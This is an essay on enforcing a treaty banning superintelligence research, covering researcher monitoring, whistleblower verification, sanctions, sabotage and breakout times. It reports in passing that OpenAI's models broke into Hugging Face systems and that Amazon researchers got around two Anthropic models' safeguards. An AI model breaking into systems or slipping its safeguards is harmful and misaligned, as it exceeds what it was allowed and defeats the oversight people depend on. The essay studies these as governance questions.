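Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers whose work was close to the banned research, told them what the ban covered, and punished those who broke it. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. They cite the fines and prison terms for disclosing American nuclear secrets, and suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

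American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials would also monitor where these people work. Both countries could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. Neither article requires a personal licence or stops anyone from travelling.

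Some of the same researchers had earlier listed stronger options in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could track the location and affiliation of key researchers, to check that they had not joined a secret project, and could monitor their computers. They rate the technology for tracking people as highly ready, meaning that there are no technical obstacles. They rate monitoring computers and defining the forbidden lines of research as "medium", meaning that both still need significant work. The ratings don't cover whether a court or a researcher would accept the measures. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would be much more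 invasive.

Employment records could show that forty specialists had left their jobs in the same month for an unknown firm. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would find it hard to recruit them in secret. But employment records would not reveal two friends working on an unusual idea in their spare time. Monitoring their computers might, but officials would also see their letters, medical searches and everything else they did on those machines. A theorist could also make a lot of progress on paper, which this monitoring would miss.

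### Who counts as a researcher?

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

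The table shows how the work grows with the size of the group. It is based on three invented figures: four interviews per person a year, 200 interviews per team a year, and 1% of honest people coming under suspicion each year.

| Who is covered | People | Interviews a year | Teams | Honest people wrongly suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key figures in frontier development | 500 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
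| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280,000 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 4 million | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 40 million | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The first two rows are well within what governments can manage. Several million Americans hold security clearances, although they applied for them and can give them up. An AI engineer on the treaty's list could not get off it by changing jobs, because Article IX covers people who have done restricted research before. For the chip industry, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead of their million employees, which seems sensible because building a chip factory takes many people.

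A short list covers people who are good at the current method, but Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers could easily be outside the 5,000, and perhaps outside the 70,000. To find them in advance, a government would have to interview people further down the table, most of whom would be students and programmers with no prospect of building anything dangerous.

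### What China and the United States already do

China has gone furthest in restricting movement. By May 2026, its government agencies had begun requiring top AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some had to hand their passports to their employers. By September, the requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. It is not a total ban on travel, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of all restricted staff. All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

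A Chinese regulation on exit and entry came into force on 15 September. Officials may stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The clause on technology sets no limit on how long a ban lasts, while bans for the other offences in the same article last between six months and three years. Officials normally have to explain a ban in writing, but they may skip this where it could affect national security, so an engineer might first hear of the ban at the border. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

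These measures are meant to keep know-how from the United States, and China's own AI research continues. They show that a government can restrict travel by its leading AI staff within months. However, Bloomberg's report, as quoted in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), suggests that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Some would presumably leave before anyone thought them important enough to restrict.

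When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains this "deemed export" rule to employers in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The rule does not cover research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, according to the bureau's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. Article VIII would cover such research, because publishing a new training method makes it available to everyone at once.

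In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also shut out its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts argued that the directive could help America's adversaries, ABC News reported in *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. A lasting rule of this kind would affect much of the field, because roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

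Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would fill out a detailed questionnaire, answer questions about their finances, and be checked continuously. Under a presidential memorandum from June, federal agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting.

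This is the closest thing to a licence for AI researchers, but it is much milder than a research ban because it only restricts access to particular systems. An employee who resigns loses that access, so the company has no further reason to check them. Under Article IX, the concern is what people know, which they still have after they resign.

Vetting also has critics who want to go further. In a January 2026 letter, some of them complained that checks on Chinese scientists at the national laboratories could overwhelm the staff who do them and would miss links to the Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2026). A House bill introduced in August would bar certain foreign nationals from those laboratories, according to the AIP's page *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). Excluding people by nationality is the easy alternative for officials who don't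 trust their own vetting.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

The closest legal precedent for Article VIII is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all information about the manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, including information that private citizens worked out for themselves. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The born-secret doctrine had its main test in 1979, when a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a similar account, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

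The law delayed *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article by half a year. No one is known to have built a bomb from it, but that is little evidence for the value of secrecy, because a reader would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial programme. Someone who learns a forbidden AI method needs chips, but if the method is good enough, they may need very few, and then there is no comparable second barrier.

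The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has been more effective within its narrow field. It lets US agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application, which bars the inventor from disclosing or publishing the invention and, in some cases, from using it. Scher and colleagues note that officials have imposed hundreds of these orders on inventions in cryptography. Strong encryption still spread around the world. The law also depends on inventors bringing their ideas to the government, and AI researchers often post theirs online without applying for a patent.

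Governments have also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research instead. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, funded former Soviet scientists so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. It supported tens of thousands of people and kept many of them in touch with colleagues abroad. It is hard to know how much proliferation this prevented, because nobody has counted the offers the scientists turned down. The idea suits AI in one respect, since a ban would suddenly put a small group of highly skilled people out of work. However, the Soviet scientists had lost their pay when their state collapsed, while leading AI researchers would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

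In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Most scientists complied without anyone watching them. The US government turned the limits into rules for research it funded, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will hold back when they share a fear, but weaker evidence that they would accept a halt lasting decades, because the biologists gave up only a few experiments and no giant companies yet depended on the forbidden ones for their value.

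### Speech, teaching and the right to leave

Free-speech critics would object first to the ban on publishing and teaching. A lecturer could presumably keep teaching the transformer, which is already in textbooks, but would have to drop a newer method once the Research Controls division prohibited it. The division could also redraw the categories as conditions changed. When the limits are uncertain and the penalties severe, cautious researchers will avoid work that might be prohibited, so some permitted research will stop too.

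Supporters see part of this effect as a benefit. tsvibt argues that a ban would slow the work even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to do work that they can publish and that their society approves of. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. If they are right, a ban could achieve a lot without tracking anyone's movements or reading anyone's files. Such a ban would mostly miss people who don't care about publishing, including anyone in a secret state programme.

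Restrictions could also hold back the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Training with human feedback, for instance, grew out of attempts to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made language models far more useful. A reviewer under the treaty would have good reasons both to approve and to forbid a similar proposal. The controlled class exists for such cases, but the researcher would have to wait for permission and work under observation.

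The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, though it allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. The draft asks for no exit bans. Barnett warns, however, that tracking and interviews would fail if researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate, which would give governments a motive to keep them at home. That motive would weaken as more countries joined, because researchers who moved between member countries could still be interviewed.

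Scher and colleagues reply to such objections that narrow rules would do little damage outside AI, that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that paid alternatives can soften the loss. The payments would be affordable. Assuming, for illustration, a salary of $500,000, employing all 5,000 technical staff on something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, and employing all 70,000 conference attendees would cost $35 billion. This would compensate people for lost careers, but it wouldn't help the hospital engineer, who still has her job and wants to tell other hospitals how to read scans at half the cost.

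### If AI systems do the research

All these controls assume that the researchers are human, and Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can do the research. In August 2025, they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now expects AI to take on more of the work, so there may be little time left to impose such a halt.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could add a ban on accelerating AI research to the rules that govern their models' behavior. They rate this as technically ready. It could work for models run on a company's servers, where the company can also check what customers ask for, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could train the ban out of it.

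A small cluster might then do the work of a fair-sized laboratory. Sixteen H100s at full speed could run about 5 to 53 copies of a GPT-4-class model day and night at roughly the pace of human thought, based on the range Aguirre gives. GPT-4 itself is a weak researcher, and a better model might need more computation per copy. The copies would also need more chips to test their ideas, so monitoring large data centres would still slow them down.

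Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. To detect such research, inspectors would need to know what people were asking their models to do, including on clusters the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

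## Can insiders and citizens replace state surveillance?

Inspectors would have to read private requests to learn what people are asking their models to do, but those people's colleagues may already know. Engineers, electricians and suppliers see things at work that a power meter doesn't record. Societal verification relies on such people, instead of instruments or spies, to detect treaty violations. It could replace much of the surveillance a ban would need, if enough people know about each violation and dare to report it.

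### An idea from nuclear disarmament

Leo Szilard described the risk to informants in a March 1945 memo meant for President Roosevelt. After the First World War, many Germans were willing to tell Allied inspectors about breaches of the limits on German arms, but courts gave heavy sentences to those who did because the Treaty of Versailles had left Germany's espionage law in force. The Global Fissile Material Report's *Societal Verification* (2009) quotes Szilard's conclusion that inspectors could appeal to physicists for information only if someone guaranteed the safety of the physicists' families.

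Around 1960, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised UN Charter that would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it to UN inspectors. Informants would have been offered rewards and asylum, and punishing them would have been banned. Lewis Bohn wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret. In a 1961 short story, Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved false.

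The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, revived the idea after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that 90–95% effective inspections are generally good enough for other weapons, but not for a world without nuclear weapons, where a state with a few hidden bombs could blackmail the rest. He wanted the disarmament treaty to make reporting a right and a duty under every member's national law. Ordinary citizens would report what they came across, and scientists and engineers would watch for suspicious projects in their own fields.

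No government has been bound by such a clause. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree on it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. The Global Fissile Material Report suggests that governments are reluctant partly because, although they like to pass on information about their rivals, they worry that independent informants might expose them too.

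### What a working system would need

Suppose a technician works at a data centre with a hall of 2,000 AI chips that her employer has not declared to the treaty's inspectors. If a government combined Article X of the draft superintelligence agreement with the safeguards that Baker and colleagues propose, she could report it as follows:

1. Her government has made the report legal. Any confidentiality agreement that forbids it is void.
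2. Every few months, she and her colleagues each visit a nearby building that the inspectors guard. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the employer can't tell who had something to say.
3. In the building, she reads the parts of the employer's declaration that concern her work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see her screen. She notices that the hall is missing.
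4. She tells the inspectors about the hall. She may not hand over any models, data or code.
5. If her employer or government retaliates against her or her family, that is itself a violation of the treaty. Other member states offer them asylum and safe passage.
6. Investigators compare her account with chip sales and power use, and if it seems credible, a member state can request an inspection.
7. If the investigators confirm her report, she may receive a reward.

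Employees would visit inspectors in person because encrypted messaging can't protect a message if a camera is filming the sender's screen or the state has tampered with her computer. Visits by all of the about 100,000 employees at a chipmaker such as TSMC would be impractical, so Baker and colleagues would limit them mainly to the most relevant staff. An employer might send impostors, but inspectors could test whether visitors knew what their jobs required, and any impostor could reveal the trick.

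Rewards for whistleblowers have worked in finance. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million. Since each award is 10–30% of the penalties the tip helped secure, those penalties came to at least $2 billion. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option, but warn it may look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Rotblat feared payment would encourage false reports.

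False reports could be a serious problem even if informants aren't paid. If a million people in the chip industry could report, and one in 10,000 made a mistaken or malicious report each year, investigators would receive 100 false reports a year. A government planning a violation might also deliberately flood the system with false reports. Rotblat would therefore ignore anonymous reports, check each informant's good faith and perhaps penalise deliberate lies. Article X allows anonymous reports, which are safer for the informant but make her harder to question.

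Article X also has a gap. The treaty's technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese project, the Chinese government would receive the report. Even without the engineer's name, it might contain details that only a handful of people could have known. The same two governments, through the Executive Council, would then decide whether anyone had retaliated. The draft would be safer if the technical body could withhold an informant's report from the government accused in it.

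### How likely is someone to talk?

Suppose N people know about a violation and each has an independent chance q of reporting it within a year. As with random checks of a log, the probability of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

| People who know | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

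At q = 1%, a project of 200 people would probably come to light within a year, while a team of five probably would not. Large AI projects have involved more than 200 people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres.

A report also has to come in time. If a project of 200 people took only three months, the chance that someone would report it before it finished would be about 40%, even if each person's annual chance of reporting (q) were 1%.

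The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. Suppose there is an even chance that the project's leaders frighten everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of exposure in a project of 200 falls from 87% to 49%. Adding staff hardly raises it, because it can't exceed 50% however many people work there. Colleagues may also each wait for someone else to speak, in which case q falls as N rises. On the other hand, one person's report may give others the courage to report.

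The value of q also varies from one project to the next. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project, watch them and tell each of them as little as possible. If vetting cut q from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of exposing the project of 200 would drop to 18%. Keeping the project to five people would hide it better but lose the work of the other 195. That loss shrinks as AI does more of the research, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken every method that relies on staff.

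### What happened in secret weapons programmes

Historical cases suggest that q can be far below 1%. The staff figures here are approximate.

| Programme | People | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at its peak | About three years from the public | The US announced it after bombing Hiroshima; spies inside had already told Moscow |
| Israel's Dimona plant | 2,700 | More than 20 years before an insider published evidence of bomb-making | The technician Mordechai Vanunu gave photographs to the *Sunday Times* in 1986 |
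| Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat | 30,000 or more at its peak | About 15 years | A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | 300 by 1989 | More than ten years | The president announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled them |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | Several thousand | Through the 1980s | Inspectors and a defector revealed it after the 1991 Gulf War |

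Biopreparat is the most worrying precedent, because its work broke a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed. Ken Alibek learned this after he joined in 1975, but his superiors also told him that the United States had its own secret programme. The Global Fissile Material Report says he then had no difficulty doing the work. He revealed the details only after leaving the country. Researchers in a secret AI project might be just as persuaded by the claim that a rival country has one too.

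If Biopreparat employed an average of 20,000 people over its 15 years of secrecy, it had one exposure, Pasechnik's defection, in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 200 people would stay hidden for 1,500 years on average. At Dimona's rate, assuming an average of 2,000 staff over 25 years, the same project would stay hidden for 250 years. Each estimate rests on one event, and both programmes are famous partly because they stayed secret for so long. Their staff also had no safe way to report them. Vanunu spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents kidnapped him abroad. A treaty with secure reporting channels and asylum ought to do better, but it would have to raise q, the annual chance that a given worker exposes the project, at least a few hundredfold to reach 1%.

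Rotblat was more hopeful because of a 1958 poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion and its partners in six countries. At least half of the respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84%, compared with 69% of everyone else. But scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the sample, all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes.

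*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal they remain. The historical cases support the more cautious view, at least for state projects whose staff believe they are defending their country.

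Outsiders can sometimes discover secret facilities that insiders don't report. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although a foreign government may have supplied the information. Private analysts have used commercial satellite images to identify nuclear sites, and could do the same for large data centres. The Princeton workshop report warns that most such analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to look at countries their governments already suspect. If a treaty relied on these analysts, they might watch China's data centres much more closely than America's.

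### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Employees of AI companies who report a danger have patchy protection today. In the United States, federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but private employees mostly have to show that their employer broke a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. California's SB 53 covers some of these risks, but the paper notes that it protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

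Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to employees of AI companies. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a broader House bill on 9 October. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

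Employers can also buy silence. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Article X would void the part of any such promise that covered treaty violations.

The European Union has gone further with its 2019 whistleblower directive, which bars retaliation against workers who report breaches of many EU laws and generally makes an employer who punishes them prove it had another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. But the protection doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. It would also be of little use to an engineer in a secret military project, because the directive leaves national security and classified information to the member states.

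China appears to have no law that specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report unlawful services, and some other regulations reward employees who expose their firms, but all these reports go to the Chinese state. Someone who gave secrets about a state project to a foreign or international body could face life in prison. China would therefore have to rewrite its secrecy laws before Article X could protect anyone there, and the United States would have to do the same for its classified projects. Szilard identified the same problem in the Versailles treaty.

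### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave no further details.

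The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

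Without seeing the messages and policies, an outsider can't tell which account is right. Both sides could be sincere, because an evaluator needs confidential information and a company needs rules about who may share it. The case also doesn't show that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face incident, since the company had disclosed it in July and METR published a detailed report in late August.

The dispute does show why a reporting channel needs agreed limits. Korbak was in contact with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited, yet he and the company disagree about what he was allowed to tell it. In the system Baker and colleagues propose, the employer and the inspectors would agree in advance on what staff may disclose. An independent body could also examine the evidence after a dismissal. Without one, colleagues can only guess why the three lost their jobs. The researchers fear that the company's messages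 about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement. If that is true, q has fallen at OpenAI whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

### When does reporting become spying?

A government that replaced its cameras with informers could know just as much about its citizens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 190,000 unofficial informers in 1989, about one for every 90 inhabitants. The informers reported on friends, colleagues and sometimes spouses. Rotblat knew that his proposal carried "the stigma of spying on one's colleagues", and hoped that people would develop a loyalty to mankind above their loyalty to their nation.

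Reporting an employer differs from informing for the Stasi. The technician reports on work that the treaty regulates, at an organisation more powerful than she is. Investigators check her claims before anyone acts on them, and the employer can answer. Stasi informers helped the stronger side, usually without the subject's knowledge, and many of their reports concerned people's opinions and private lives.

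A duty to report would remove some of that difference. If silence were a crime, as Bohn wanted, people who had only heard a rumour would have reason to report it to protect themselves, and investigators would have more false reports to sort through. Article X gives people a right to report but no duty to do so, which seems wiser. Rotblat also suggested that scientists' organisations keep a register of their colleagues and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought they could do this "without appearing to spy", but they would still be keeping files on people who had done nothing wrong.

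Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers might also have to train automated AI engineers to report violations. In a large laboratory, this could make up for the loss of human staff who could have reported them. But in a letting agency, a model trained the same way would be reading staff emails and reporting what it found.

Whether insiders and citizens can replace state surveillance depends mostly on the size of the forbidden activity. A data centre with 10,000 chips has builders, suppliers and engineers who might report it, and they would be reporting on an organisation rather than a friend or relative. A small business such as a letting agency has only a few clerks and perhaps someone who looks after the computers. If a ban extended to home computers, only family, friends and neighbours would be likely to know about a violation. Most violations would involve so few people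 that, even if each had a 1% chance of reporting, they would rarely be exposed.

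## What could be done to states and groups that refuse?

A technician can report a violation but can't make the violator stop. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and audit. But auditors can do little once a government stops letting them in. For such cases, supporters of a ban propose trade pressure, which can escalate to air strikes.

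| Measure | Who would decide | On what evidence | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips and cloud access | Exporting governments; under the draft agreement, also its technical body | A suspicion, or the fact that a country hasn't joined | Sales and service resume; customers have lost time and money |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Individual governments or the UN Security Council | Whatever persuades them | Governments lift the measures, sometimes after years |
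| Prosecution | National prosecutors and courts | Proof that satisfies a criminal court | Acquittal or appeal, sometimes compensation |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever issues the chips' permits; under Plan A, either the US or China | A failed check, or one government's suspicion | The chips come back on, but services that need them have been down |
| Sabotage | Under the draft, any member acting alone | "Credible evidence" | A review, if anyone learns who did it |
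| Military attack | Under the draft, any member acting alone | "Credible evidence" | A review, after people may have died |

Under the draft agreement, a government that suspects another member of a violation first notifies it. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council takes up the case. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. If these findings had to be unanimous, as decisions on challenge inspections do, either the US or China could block a finding against itself.

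### Cutting off chips, services and money

Refusing to sell chips to a country works well if it has few, but slowly if it already has many. With 100,000 H100s, a government could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, long before the lack of new chips affected it. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

Access to a model on someone else's servers can end within hours, as it did when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how little evidence the public has seen for that decision. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and the company's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent its letter, which according to Anthropic gave no specific details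 of the security concern. It is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's finding. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would evaluate such claims and have a range of proportionate remedies. His case seems strong, since the measure was reversible and its target was an American company with good lawyers, yet outsiders still couldn't tell whether the government was right. A foreign laboratory facing sabotage would have far fewer ways to object.

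Governments can penalize refusal with sanctions, such as freezing a company's assets, barring banks from dealing with it and refusing visas to its researchers. Barnett thinks such pressure might be enough if only a few states held out, but says that enough untracked hardware in those states could make a ban unworkable. Governments and companies may also be tempted to hold out. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty, Scher (2025) concedes that they could see a very large upside in AI, and that the AI market is much larger than the markets in the precedents he discusses.

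### A court without police

Prosecution suits groups that operate in a country willing to enforce the ban. A letting agency that refused to comply, for example, would face its local police and a local judge. A company is harder to prosecute if its government protects it.

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce looks to the International Criminal Court (ICC) for lessons, because AI developers are mostly companies and individuals, whereas arms-control bodies deal mainly with states. The ICC takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute it genuinely. Under the same principle, each country would deal with its own developers first, and an international body would step in if a country shielded them. It could also pursue a company that trained a forbidden model in a lax country and sold the results in a strict one.

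The International Criminal Court has no police, so it relies on the government of whatever country a suspect is in to carry out its warrants. Its judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023. When he visited Mongolia in September 2024, the government had a duty as a member of the court to arrest him, but it did not, and received him with a guard of honour. Philippine police did arrest former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague, but by then his family had fallen out with the sitting president.

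The United States, China and Russia have never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). Pearce thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and notes that the ICC tries people, not companies. He still thinks a treaty needs some penalty and a way to compel third parties to cooperate. Compelling cooperation is the harder requirement to meet, because the governments whose help matters most are the most able to resist pressure.

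### Sabotage and air strikes

Article XII of the draft agreement covers what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions: cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, and military attacks on its hardware or buildings. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and nobody may use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

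The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise an attacker who had no good reason, but it does not have to approve the action beforehand. Scher and colleagues hope that rulings within days will persuade members to wait, but admit that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They spell out the use of force because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind countries outside the treaty, though, and they are among the most likely targets.

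The legality of using force would also be disputed. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about how far the right covers future dangers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the further question of whether AI companies and scientists become legal targets if an army depends on their systems.

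A cyberattack or a small strike on a data centre's power supply or cooling equipment could stop a training run without hitting the chips. Timing matters more than the choice of weapon, because once the run is finished, someone may already have carried a copy of the weights out of the building.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the use of force in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would have no reason to break the ban. A government that didn't understand might still back down if the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their own survival. If it went ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares think limited military action would be justified, and even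 war if that government escalated.

They concede that a reckless state might proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are badly wrong. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to 5% than to certainty. A government could therefore accept a fairly common expert view and still be tempted to cheat.

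Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike did severe damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a copied AI model would be easier to hide than the uranium.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a government's decision to break the rules and its success. For nuclear weapons, it usually means the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran lengthened this from two or three months to about a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

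For AI, the interval depends on how many chips the violator has and how large a run it needs. The table applies to chips that are already connected and are as fast as an H100.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The draft's procedure takes about six days even if the council decides instantly, with five for the explanation and one for inspectors to get into the site. That is fast for arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone. It would still be too slow for every run in the first column and for the largest cluster in the second.

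Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a data centre has begun a forbidden run, and an inspection could find out within a week. The government can wait for the inspectors if the run takes 116 days, but if it takes three days, the government has to decide whether to act while there is still an 80% chance that no forbidden run has begun.

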